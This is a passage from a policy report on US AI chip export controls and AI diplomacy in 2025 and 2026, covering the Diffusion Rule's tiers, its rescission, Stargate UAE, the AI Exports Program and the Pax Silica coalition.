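BIS named two criteria for choosing the 18 partners in the first group. The government had to have measures that kept advanced technology from being passed on, and local companies had to be likely to use AI in ways that served the security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its allies. BIS did not explain how it had applied these criteria to particular countries. All 18 partners were democracies, but BIS did not give that as the reason for choosing them.

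Being a democracy was not enough to qualify for the first group. Seventeen of the EU's 27 members were outside it, including Poland, Portugal, Greece and the Baltic states. Nineteen of NATO's 32 members were also outside it, although Ireland, which is neutral, was included. Portugal, a founding member of NATO, had the same basic limit as Saudi Arabia.

Existing export law does not explain the choice either. BIS already had a list of more than 30 countries that it treated favorably for other sensitive goods, and Poland, Portugal, Switzerland and India were on it.

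Intelligence ties match the first group much better. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 described 14 countries, the Five Eyes and nine European states, that exchange intercepted communications. All 14 were in the first group. The other five members were Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which are essential to making chips; Ireland, where American cloud companies have many data centers; and Finland. The match may be partly a coincidence, since countries that share secrets also tend to have strong export controls and large technology companies, but it suggests that BIS was looking for governments it already trusted with secrets.

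*Common Code* had also required such ties, and all ten of its proposed founding members were in the first group. Neither list included India.

The rule did refer to democracy in its conditions for data centers. Approved companies had to ensure that nobody used their chips for censorship, unlawful surveillance or the repression of democracy. This requirement applied to companies, so an absolute monarchy could host a data center without changing how it governed.

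The governments in the first group had not negotiated the rule and had no vote on it, and Washington could change the list by itself, so the group was not an alliance in the usual sense. BIS described how a country could double its limit but gave no procedure for joining the first group. Several of the 5G-era proposals, by contrast, had promised members a share in the decisions.

### Objections and the defense

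The European Commission objected on the day BIS issued the rule. Vice president Henna Virkkunen and trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said the EU should be able to buy American chips without limits, and called such purchases "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". The rule also divided the EU's single market, in which goods normally move freely between members. A German company that bought chips under the exemption had to promise not to pass them to a Polish one without American permission.

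Poland's government protested, and Swiss officials raised the matter with Washington. Poland spent a larger share of its national income on defense than any other NATO member, so its place in the middle group was hard to justify as a judgment about its loyalty. The rule probably caused more offense than practical harm, since few countries in the middle group were planning anything close to 50,000 H100s in 2025. The limits mattered most to those with very large projects, such as the Gulf states, India and Malaysia.

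Nvidia, which had an interest in selling to as many countries as possible, called the rule "misguided". Ned Finkle, its head of government affairs, complained that the administration had drafted the rule's more than 200 pages in secret, and argued that the rule would weaken American companies without reducing any threat. In February 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, supported security standards for data centers but wanted to abolish the limits on the quantity of chips. He argued that countries that could not count on American chips would turn to China, as many had done for 5G equipment.

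Smith's comparison is only partly right. Huawei could offer 5G equipment in large quantities at a low price. But it makes a small fraction of the AI chips Nvidia does, and has plenty of buyers for them at home. In 2025 a country in the middle group had nowhere else to get 50,000 comparable chips. Smith's objection is stronger over a longer period. BIS planned to review the limits every year and had set none for after 2027, so a government planning a ten-year investment would have had good reason to look for a second supplier.

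BIS had answered some of these complaints in the rule itself. It accepted that the world would not get the full benefit of AI unless foreign companies could buy many chips, and that American developers might need large data centers abroad. It argued that the exemptions left most trade alone and that the limits affected only quantities large enough to train the most advanced models. A country could get more chips by offering security assurances. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, allowed 120 days for comments and said that the next administration might make changes.

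Anthropic supported the rule, in line with Amodei's essay. In its comments that April, it asked BIS to lower the 1,700-chip limit for small orders, which it thought smugglers would exploit. It also asked BIS to make it easier for trustworthy countries in the middle group to get more chips, which would have addressed much of the European complaint.

### The rescission

BIS announced on May 13, 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. President Trump arrived in Saudi Arabia the same day to promote American business, including AI projects that the limits would have held back. According to Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and likely to hinder American innovation, and promised a much simpler replacement. BIS also said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them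 second-class status.

The criticism that the rule was complex was fair, since it had two kinds of approval, overlapping exemptions and limits that changed every quarter. BIS could have simplified the rule or moved Poland and Portugal into the first group, but the administration objected to the basic idea of rationing chips among friendly countries. It soon set up a program to promote exports of American AI.

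BIS continued to pursue controls against China when it announced that it was rescinding the rule. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) lists three documents that BIS published with the announcement. They covered chips used to train AI models, ways for companies to keep chips from being diverted, and the legal risks of using China's own advanced chips.

The promised replacement took 18 months, and until then the old rule stayed in the regulations but was not enforced. The July 2025 text in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025) still lists the 18 partners, followed by an empty list for countries that had earned a higher limit through assurances. BIS sent a new rule to the White House for review on February 26, 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*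 (2026).

The long delay confused companies about which rules still applied. On May 31, 2026, BIS had to confirm that the 2023 license requirement for foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies was still in force, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Earlier that month, the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, had issued a legal decision, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), on how the law that lets Congress review new regulations applies to the rescission, which was announced in a press release.

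Meanwhile, the administration relaxed the controls on China. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed case-by-case review of some chip exports that BIS would previously have expected to refuse. The change followed Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which has the same processing power as the H100 but more memory. Chinese companies could now apply for better chips than those in the Memphis data center, a year after BIS had proposed to limit Portugal's imports.

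### The rule of November 2026

BIS formally repealed the framework on November 19, 2026. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS 2026) removed the worldwide license requirement and the national limits that came with it, so Poland and the other excluded EU members can again buy chips without a license. It also removed the control on model weights, though Washington had already turned to other controls on models in June 2026. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to BIS (2026).

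The new rule's main purpose is to stop Chinese companies from renting the chips they cannot buy. Exporters need a license to send chips to any data center, in any country, that they know will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a total processing performance of 12 million, or about 760 H100s. Data centers that already provide more than that have 90 days to get a license. BIS exempted systems that recommend products or videos because it does not consider them a comparable threat.

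The 2025 rule restricted renting out chips to train the most advanced models, but a Chinese company could still have rented them to train smaller models or run finished ones. The new rule covers both training and running models, but a data center has to find out who its customers are and who owns them. A Chinese company could also split its work among unconnected data centers and stay below the threshold at each, because BIS adds together only the capacity of sites that are linked and run as one system.

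The new rule also sets different terms for different countries. It requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers diversion likely. According to Morrison Foerster, it also restores earlier requirements for other groups of countries, which include Saudi Arabia and the UAE. Brazil and Indonesia are democracies, and Singapore helped lead the AI safety institutes' joint tests, but that did not exempt them from the license requirement, just as being a democracy had not helped Portugal in 2025.

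American companies do not need the new licenses for their data centers in the five countries as long as the exporter reports the shipments, but British, Japanese and other allied companies do. The 2025 rule had given companies from all 18 partners a privileged status that they could use abroad. In these five countries, BIS now gives that advantage only to American companies. BIS also warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face restrictions on their exports to the United States.

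## American AI infrastructure in partner countries, 2025 and 2026

Over nine days in May 2025, American policy shifted from rationing AI chips for friendly countries to promoting their sale. On May 7, OpenAI offered to help foreign governments build data centers. On May 13, the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the rule that limited most countries' chip imports. On May 15, President Trump and the president of the United Arab Emirates unveiled plans for a campus in Abu Dhabi that could hold many times as many chips as the rule's basic limit for the whole country. The administration still restricted sales to China, but it now wanted other countries to run their AI on American technology before China had enough chips to export.

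### OpenAI for Countries

In January 2025, OpenAI announced Stargate, a venture with Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank to build data centers in the United States. By May, work on the first site, in Abilene, Texas, was under way, and OpenAI (2025) wrote that many governments were asking for "their own Stargates". Through OpenAI for Countries, the company offered them a data center in their own country, which would keep their citizens' data there, and a version of ChatGPT adapted to the local language and culture for use in health care, education and public services. OpenAI and local investors would also invest in a fund for the country's start-ups.

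In return, a partner country would help pay for the data center and invest in Stargate's expansion, including in the United States. According to Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI*, OpenAI and the US government, which controls exports, would decide together where to deploy OpenAI's technology. OpenAI wanted ten projects in the first phase.

OpenAI called its product "democratic AI", by which it meant that people are free to choose how they use and direct AI, governments do not use AI to amass control, and companies compete in a free market. None of these conditions requires a country to hold elections, whereas every 5G-era proposal with a membership test had assumed that members would. A monarchy with open markets could meet the first and third. The second is the most demanding, but the announcement included no way to check whether a government met it and no penalty for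 failing to do so.

Ten days later OpenAI added a short paper on security, whose principles included keeping "the world's most advanced AI infrastructure in America". OpenAI said nobody would get access to its models or information systems without its direct approval. It would also assess the risks of each new model before deploying it, because some advanced models might be too dangerous for certain locations, and it was consulting the American officials in charge of export controls. A country could therefore pay for a data center and still have to wait for the newest model, or never get to run it there.

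These restrictions make sense as protection against theft of model weights, but they mean that the "sovereignty" OpenAI offered the partner covered the data and not the model.

### Stargate UAE

The UAE was the first partner. A campus in Abu Dhabi was to cover 10 square miles and use 5 gigawatts of power. Its first phase is Stargate UAE, a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster that the Emirati AI company G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank.

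Meta's cluster for Llama 3, which ran 16,000 H100s on 27 megawatts, gives a rough idea of how many chips this much power can support.

| Stage | Power | H100s at the same power per chip |
|---|---|---|
| First part of Stargate UAE | 200 megawatts | 119,000 |
| All of Stargate UAE | 1 gigawatt | 590,000 |
| Whole campus | 5 gigawatts | 3 million |

The first 200 megawatts would exceed the national limit in the January 2025 rule (50,000 H100s, or 100,000 with security assurances), though that limit did not cover data centers built by approved American companies. The finished campus would have slightly more computing power than ChinaTalk's estimate for all of China in 2026. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the real figures would be higher.

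According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the UAE promised strict measures against the diversion of chips, and the UAE and the United States agreed to check who the customers were. The computing power is reserved for approved cloud providers and American "hyperscalers", companies such as Microsoft and Amazon that run very large data centers. They could serve almost half the world's population from Abu Dhabi without long delays. The UAE also promised to finance data centers in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE, and to cut its AI ties with China.

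Reuters reported in May 2025 that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies. The Commerce Department did not authorize exports to G42 itself until November, when it approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. That was more computing power than the old rule's basic limit for the whole country.

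The United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, and Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April the Iranian military released a video that threatened Stargate UAE and showed its location on a map. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, where American troops are stationed.

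The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report from September, says that after the attacks the UAE still planned to go ahead with the first phase of the campus, with better protection against air attack, but would probably spread the rest over several sites. Officials were considering drone and missile interceptors, underground halls and, for the most sensitive data, facilities inside mountains. G42 said work was going as planned. In late October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* still gave 2026 as the date for the first 200 megawatts.

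Splitting up the campus would make it harder to train one very large model there. It would matter less for answering users' questions, which is the work the two governments emphasized when they announced the project. Electricity is another constraint, because at full size the campus could use a quarter as much power as the UAE currently does, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

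### A first partner that was not a democracy

Aschenbrenner warned in 2024 against putting the largest data centers in dictatorships. In July 2025, Lu and Winter-Levy complained in *The Other AI Race*, a Carnegie Endowment article, that US export promotion had concentrated on "wealthy dictatorships", naming the UAE and Saudi Arabia. They wanted Washington to pay more attention to countries such as Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria.

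The choice of the UAE is especially hard to reconcile with OpenAI's second mark of democratic AI. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, who controls G42, is the country's national security adviser and the president's brother. If the government wanted to use AI to monitor its critics, the company in charge of the campus could hardly refuse. The customer checks are meant to keep chips and computing power from China, and they do little to protect Emiratis from their own government.

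Supporters replied that the Gulf states would build data centers anyway and would turn to China if America refused them. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told Axios that the world would have to choose between democratic and autocratic AI. G42's history partly supports the argument that Gulf states would turn to China. The company had worked with Huawei, but by early 2024 it had sold its Chinese investments and begun removing Chinese equipment to keep its access to American technology. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 that April.

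But the same history shows how much the UAE needed American chips. China could not have supplied a campus of this size in 2025 because, as Lu and Winter-Levy noted, it was short of advanced chips itself. Washington had the leverage to ask for more, and used it to get money, security measures and the UAE's distance from China. The published terms contain no commitments on surveillance or political rights.

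The argument about Chinese supply is stronger for models and cloud services. In Southeast Asia, Chinese cloud companies typically charged 20 to 40 percent less than American ones. DeepSeek's app became the most downloaded in 140 markets within weeks of its release. Alibaba advertised its Qwen3 models as supporting 119 languages, while Meta's Llama 4 covered 12, though Lu and Winter-Levy could not tell how much of that difference was marketing. A government that wants a cheap chatbot for its schools can get one from China and run it without the best chips.

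That is more relevant to Kenya or Indonesia than to the UAE, which wanted a place among the leading AI powers and could pay for it. Lu and Winter-Levy also thought it unrealistic to demand that large developing countries give up Chinese technology altogether. If Washington insisted, it might be left with small partners such as Costa Rica and Uruguay. They suggested asking for less, such as cooperation on export controls and the removal of Chinese network equipment from sensitive systems.

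The Gulf remained the center of the policy. On November 23, 2026, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) gave the terms of an agreement with Qatar, another monarchy. The department will authorize up to 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar through 2028, with 100,000 for the national AI company QAI and 200,000 for data centers that American companies run there. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security will monitor the security conditions.

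### The American AI Exports Program

The White House's AI Action Plan, published on July 23, 2025, proposed to supply American AI to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance" and warned that countries the United States turned away would go to its rivals. The alliance had no treaty, founding meeting or list of members, and in practice a country joined by buying American AI. The plan also called for stricter enforcement of export controls, so the administration saw selling AI to friendly countries and withholding it from China as parts of one policy.

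President Trump signed an executive order the same day to promote exports of the whole AI stack. The order's aim, as quoted by CyberScoop, was to ensure that "American AI technologies, standards, and governance models are adopted worldwide". The Commerce Department launched the American AI Exports Program on October 21, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*.

The program works through consortia of companies. Each had to offer a package with every layer a foreign customer would need: hardware, data, models, cybersecurity and applications for a field such as health care. Companies could apply from April to June 2026, and the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) counted 78 applications. The department chose the first 33 consortia on November 16, almost 16 months after the order. By then it had replaced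 "AI" with "SI", for "super intelligence", in the program's name.

According to Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, American commercial diplomats show the packages to foreign governments as a "menu". When a customer picks one, the US government helps the consortium negotiate with the foreign government, reviews its export licenses faster, and gives it priority when agencies refer projects for federal loans. Since November 30, companies have also been able to apply for support for a single deal without offering the full stack. Foreign governments do not have to buy anything, and a consortium still needs its export licenses.

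Some critics doubted that the program would change much. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warned against using it to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. In December 2025, CNAS (2025) had similarly advised spending public money only on exports that matter for national security and that companies would not have made on their own. Salesforce, for example, says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries, so its next foreign contract will not show that the program works. A better test would be a data center in a country where American companies had not wanted to invest, such as Nigeria, where Amazon had only a small facility in 2025.

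The program's advocates disagreed with OpenAI about how to sell American AI. In *Comments to ITA on the AI Exports Program*, submitted to the Commerce Department, Omaar (2025) recommended stressing economic and security benefits over "values-based framing". This is sensible advice for a program with customers like the Gulf states, but it gives up the argument that had justified a coalition of democracies.

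### Agreements with Britain, Japan and South Korea

Britain signed a "Technology Prosperity Deal" with the United States on September 18, 2025, during Trump's state visit. Japan and South Korea signed similar deals in late October. All three are memorandums that create no legal obligations, and they cover AI, quantum computing and other fields.

| Partner | Main promises on AI |
|---|---|
| Britain | Joint research programs; cooperation between the two countries' AI institutes; support for data centers and AI exports |
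| Japan | Rules that favor innovation; promotion of American and Japanese AI exports; better enforcement of controls on sensitive technology |
| South Korea | Similar promises on exports and controls; fewer burdens on technology companies, including in how they store data |

The agreements resemble the 5G-era proposals more than the Gulf deals do. All three partners were on every membership list from those years, and the promises on research and technology protection are similar to items in *Common Code*. But the United States made a separate agreement with each country, and the three partners had no common body where they could outvote it or even question it jointly.

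The United States suspended the British agreement in December 2025, which held up the two countries' cooperation on AI. The agreement's text had tied it to progress on a wider trade deal, and American officials were reportedly unhappy with Britain's tax on large digital companies and with its food standards.

The companies' investments were formally separate. OpenAI, Nvidia and the British company Nscale had announced Stargate UK during the same state visit. OpenAI planned to start with up to 8,000 Nvidia chips in early 2026 and might later have used 31,000, but in April 2026 it put the project on hold, citing energy costs and regulation. Microsoft took capacity meant for OpenAI at Stargate Norway, a project announced in July 2025 with a planned 100,000 Nvidia chips near Narvik. In South Korea, two days after the technology agreement, Nvidia promised more than 260,000 chips to the government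 and to companies such as Samsung and Hyundai. The buyers would own their chips and could run Korean models on them.

OpenAI meanwhile focused more on getting people to use AI. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who heads OpenAI for Countries, wrote in OpenAI's *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026) that many countries were using only part of what AI could do. The most active users used about seven times as much of the models' advanced reasoning as typical users. Governments can address such a gap with training and subscriptions, which cost far less than a data center.

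On November 17, 2026, OpenAI and the Chilean government agreed to explore training for civil servants and help for start-ups, with support from the exports program. The agreement is not binding and specifies no investment (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups*). The UAE, by contrast, got a gigawatt of data center capacity, although Chile is a stable democracy in the Western Hemisphere, the region for which OpenAI had proposed its North American Compact two years earlier.

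### The CNAS plan for partnerships

CNAS published the fullest American argument for this kind of diplomacy in July 2025, in Janet Egan's *Global Compute and National Security*. Egan called compute the best means the United States had of shaping AI around the world. She thought restrictions alone would not preserve it, because power shortages and slow permits were holding back data centers at home, while smugglers, Chinese investors and allies looking for other suppliers were weakening the American position abroad. CNAS (2025) summarized her recommendations for particular partners:

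- The United States should keep building secure data centers with the UAE and Saudi Arabia, with safeguards to stop them from overtaking it in AI compute.
- It should negotiate individual agreements with Brazil and India, to draw two large countries with ambitions in AI closer to it.
- Australia and Britain should become trusted partners for frontier AI through AUKUS, their existing security pact with the United States, and help make up for the shortage of power and sites in America.

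CNAS had also helped write *Common Code* in 2020. That plan called for ten founding democracies, each with a vote, and put off India's membership until later. Five years later, CNAS recommended that the United States build a separate relationship with each of six countries, two of which, the UAE and Saudi Arabia, were not democracies. Egan still gave the countries different roles based on trust. Only Australia and Britain would be partners in frontier AI, while the Gulf states would host data centers under supervision.

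The US government has followed the advice on the Gulf more closely than the rest. It agreed an AI Opportunity Partnership with India, but the November 2026 chip rule requires licenses for many exports to Brazil, which is unlikely to bring Brazil closer to the United States. The suspension of the British agreement also went against Egan's idea of relying on the closest allies for frontier AI.

Egan expected partners to worry about sovereignty and suggested technical methods to protect their data. She also recommended giving them useful applications so that fewer would want frontier computing power of their own. That would suit the United States, but it would not give governments worried about dependence what they are asking for.

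### Dependence on American companies

A data center inside a country's borders keeps data nearby, shortens delays and gives local courts and police authority over the building. American authorities may still be able to obtain the data, because the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets them demand data from American companies wherever those companies store it.

The country also still depends on American technology. Nvidia says its chips have no "kill switch", so chips that a customer owns would keep working after a dispute with Washington. But an American company could stop offering its model or cloud service, and BIS could refuse licenses for the next generation of chips, which would leave the data center out of date within a few years.

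In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never stopped its services to the court as a whole. European politicians have cited the case ever since as a reason to buy from European companies.

In the Atlantic Council brief *Allies and partners*, Scott and Pan (2026) found such fears reasonable. They described allies as skeptical of American intentions while Washington was involved in territorial disputes, and saw the fear of being shut off as one cause of the EU's plans for its own "AI factories" and cloud services. In early 2026, they wrote, a real break with American suppliers was still more a risk than a fact.

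American supporters of exports sometimes describe the same dependence as an advantage. Lu and Winter-Levy wrote that the United States could limit access to cloud computing power as needed, and that a country would find it expensive to switch once it had built its services on one supplier's system. They had in mind denying access to adversaries, but a partner government has to consider that a future administration might treat it as one. American control of this computing power is a chokepoint in Farrell and Newman's sense, like the one the democracies feared a Chinese company would hold in the 5G years.

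At the AI summit in India in February 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, announced that leading AI companies from partner countries could join the American packages. A French or Indian company could then sell its model to run on American chips, and its government would be somewhat less dependent on the United States because it would not need an American model. Kratsios also announced new financing and a technology corps within the Peace Corps to help countries use AI in public services.

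Scott and Pan proposed going further by combining American and allied technology, with security standards that the governments would write together and plans for keeping services running in a political crisis. Allies could contribute chip manufacturing and advanced memory, where they are strong and the United States is weak. The chip rule of November 2026 moves away from this approach because it exempts American companies but not allied ones.

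## Pax Silica and membership without a test of democracy, 2025 and 2026

Through most of 2025 the United States made its AI agreements with partners one at a time. In December the State Department brought seven countries together in Pax Silica, a group meant to secure the whole AI supply chain, from mines to data centers. Like the 5G-era proposals, the group had a founding text and a list of members, but its members did not have to be democracies. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, and American officials had drafted a letter to tell them that they could not also join a new organization led by China.

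### The declaration

Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, organized the group. According to the Hudson Institute, he had worked at Google, advised the head of the software company Palantir and written a book on the contest with China over technology.

Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025) includes the full text of the Pax Silica Declaration, which is about 500 words long. The signatories encouraged joint projects in eight parts of the supply chain. Five belong to the AI stack (software, frontier models, communication networks, compute and chips, and advanced manufacturing), and the other three support it (transport, mineral refining and energy).

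The governments also wanted to depend less on unreliable suppliers, and said they would "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. They would cooperate in enforcing their own rules against the loss of sensitive technology, and respond to "overcapacity" and dumping, both common complaints about Chinese industry. They hoped to build trusted data centers and fiber-optic cables.

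The Pax Silica Declaration is not binding. Most of its sentences begin with phrases such as "we recognize", "we believe" and "we seek", and the governments promised to act together only "as appropriate". They created no secretariat, voting rules or budget, and no procedure for admitting or expelling a member. *Common Code*, by contrast, had set out voting procedures and a schedule of meetings in 2020. A government could sign the declaration without changing a law, which helps explain why the group grew quickly.

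The declaration does not mention democracy or human rights. It mentions frontier models once, as part of the supply chain, and the signatories made no commitment to test them.

### Members and their contributions

The founders of Pax Silica were the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Taiwan, the EU, Canada and the OECD attended the launch as guests, according to NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that Qatar became the eighth member on January 12, 2026. The United Arab Emirates joined later that month, and India signed at the AI summit in New Delhi in February.

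Fifteen countries had signed the Pax Silica declaration before the second Pax Silica summit, which the State Department held in Washington on June 25 and 26. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) counted nine new parties at the summit, while MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) counted ten. Ten fits the total of 25 signatories in ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026).

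The table shows the founders and some later members. The scores are from the 2025 survey by Freedom House, an American organization that rates political rights and civil liberties in every country from 0 to 100. That survey was the latest when the group began.

| Member | Joined | Main contribution | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | December 2025 | Chipmaking machines and chemicals | 96 |
| Australia | December 2025 | Critical minerals | 95 |
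| Britain | December 2025 | Work on standards, intelligence ties | 92 |
| United States | December 2025 | Chip design, frontier models | 84 |
| South Korea | December 2025 | Fast memory for AI chips | 81 |
| Israel | December 2025 | Chip design, military AI | 73 |
| Singapore | December 2025 | Chip factories, shipping | 48 |
| Qatar | January 2026 | Energy, money | 25 |
| United Arab Emirates | January 2026 | Energy, money, data centers | 18 |
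| India | February 2026 | Engineers, a very large market | 63 |
| Kazakhstan | June 2026 | Critical minerals | 23 |
| European Union | June 2026 | Dutch lithography machines, German electrical equipment | – |

Freedom House did not count Singapore, Qatar, the UAE or Kazakhstan as electoral democracies. The Economist Intelligence Unit's democracy index classed Qatar, the UAE and Kazakhstan as authoritarian but Singapore as a "flawed democracy", which makes Singapore the only borderline case of the four.

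Several democracies stayed outside the group. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean reports criticism of the group for leaving out Canada and Mexico. Canada scored 97, higher than any country in the table, and had been on every membership list of the 5G years. Taiwan, which scored 94, is only partly a member. Few governments recognize it as a state, and in January 2026 it endorsed the declaration's principles in a separate statement with the United States. Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* calls Taiwan perhaps the most indispensable American partner in AI and chips, so a lack of capability does not explain its partial membership.

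Helberg described the group at an event held by CSIS, a Washington think tank, as a coalition of "the world's most technologically advanced economies". That fits Japan and South Korea but not Kazakhstan, which Washington wanted for its minerals. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute gave a better description, "coalition of capabilities", in *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, 2026). A country could join if it had something the supply chain needed. But Canada, which has minerals, cheap hydroelectric power and well-known AI researchers, was absent, so relations with Washington probably mattered too.

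American officials still sometimes used the language of democracy. When India signed, the US ambassador, Sergio Gor, spoke of free nations controlling important technologies, according to Open Magazine's *India Joins Pax Silica Declaration at Global AI Impact Summit*. Qatar and the UAE, which are not democracies, had joined the month before.

An expert at the National University of Singapore told Fortune (2025) that a small founding group would make early coordination on sensitive matters easier, with countries such as the Netherlands and the UAE contributing from an "outer ring". The UAE joined the group within weeks, but the EU did not sign the declaration until June 2026. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) gave the security of chip supplies and new opportunities for European companies as the reasons for signing. The declaration does not cover AI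 regulation, so the EU could sign it without changing the AI Act.

### The AI Opportunity Statement and the San Francisco Declaration

At the June summit the State Department also offered a looser text, the Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership, usually called the AI Opportunity Statement. Thirty-five governments signed it. The opening of the version published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs refers to a "shared vision" and to building AI on trusted collaboration and fair competition.

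According to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026), the signatories promised AI regulation that favors innovation, joint research on energy and minerals, and wider access to computing power. They also agreed to explore exporting AI technology together, much as the American AI Exports Program does with companies. MLex described the statement as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. That makes it nearly the opposite of the chips-for-safety plans of 2023 and 2024.

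A smaller group went further on November 15, when the seven founders, India, Qatar and the UAE signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity at a retreat Helberg held in San Francisco. The signatories intend to protect sensitive technology, including the knowledge needed to manufacture it, and infrastructure such as ports, power systems and communication networks. Maxwell (2026), in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF*, reported that Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden were expected to sign within days.

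The ten governments also plan five working groups, which would be Pax Silica's first regular committees. The groups would cover innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and technology security. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports that the governments did not specify how they would carry out their commitments.

### Projects and money

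In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million of foreign aid into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, factories and chip supply chains, and hoped private investors and state-owned funds would add more. Congress still had to agree. As of mid-November, Bureaucracy Times could not establish that the department had spent any of the money. The $250 million would pay for 1 to 3 percent of a chip factory, by *Common Code*'s estimate of what one costs, so the fund can matter only if it attracts much larger investors.

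The department also offered up to $50 million for a "Silicon Highway", a cargo verification system that would start in Panama and might expand to other countries. It would attach cryptographic proofs to shipments to make false records easier to detect, and use AI to compare cargo lists with customs declarations. Inspectors could then concentrate on suspicious shipments and let trusted companies through faster. Companies had eight days in August to apply. The public listing showed the program's total funding as $0, and there was no confirmed winner by mid-November.

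A system like this could help against chip smuggling, which can leave mismatched customs records like those for servers shipped from Malaysia to China. But Panama is far from that route, and the system would need customs services at both ends to share their data.

The largest projects are in member or partner countries. Fedasiuk calls Fort Foundry One, a chip factory planned in Israel on land with a 99-year lease, the group's flagship. The Philippine government agreed to develop an industrial hub at New Clark City, about two hours from Manila, on an area the size of about 3,000 football fields. Officials estimate that the hub could use up to 90 million liters of water a day. More than 70 organizations formed a network to oppose it, and tens of thousands of people protested, according to Maxwell. Farmers and activists fear that it will cause water and electricity shortages and displace hundreds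 of Indigenous Ayta people.

### China's organization and the draft letter

China proposed its own group in July 2025, when Premier Li Qiang presented the idea of a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at a conference in Shanghai. He warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. President Xi Jinping launched the organization a year later, about a month after the Washington summit. He promoted China's open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as an alternative to depending on American companies.

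The offer appeals to governments that cannot afford large data centers or do not want to rely on American cloud services. It would be less appealing if China stopped publishing its best models, and Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to some of them, according to AsiaOne's *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026), a Reuters report from August.

The same report revealed the draft letter, which State Department officials had addressed to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," they wrote, and they called signing the Pax Silica Declaration a commitment, not a subscription. They said a country that signed could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with those of the United States. An American official told Reuters that the message was "you can't have it both ways",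 though the draft did not name China.

Kazakhstan caused the alarm. It had signed both American texts on June 25, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure* (2026), and then joined the Chinese organization. No other country is known to belong to both the American and Chinese groups. Kazakhstan borders China and sells it oil, gas and metals, so it has good reason to maintain relations with both powers.

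The United States would also lose from a break, since Kazakhstan has minerals that the other members want. The Times of Central Asia suggested that Kazakhstan's membership in WAICO would matter more for joint projects on advanced technology, data and digital infrastructure than for ordinary mining. The United States could therefore buy Kazakh minerals and keep its most sensitive technology out of the country without expelling Kazakhstan from Pax Silica. Another article in the same publication quoted the view that much depended on whether the United States would make technological alignment a condition of continued partnership.

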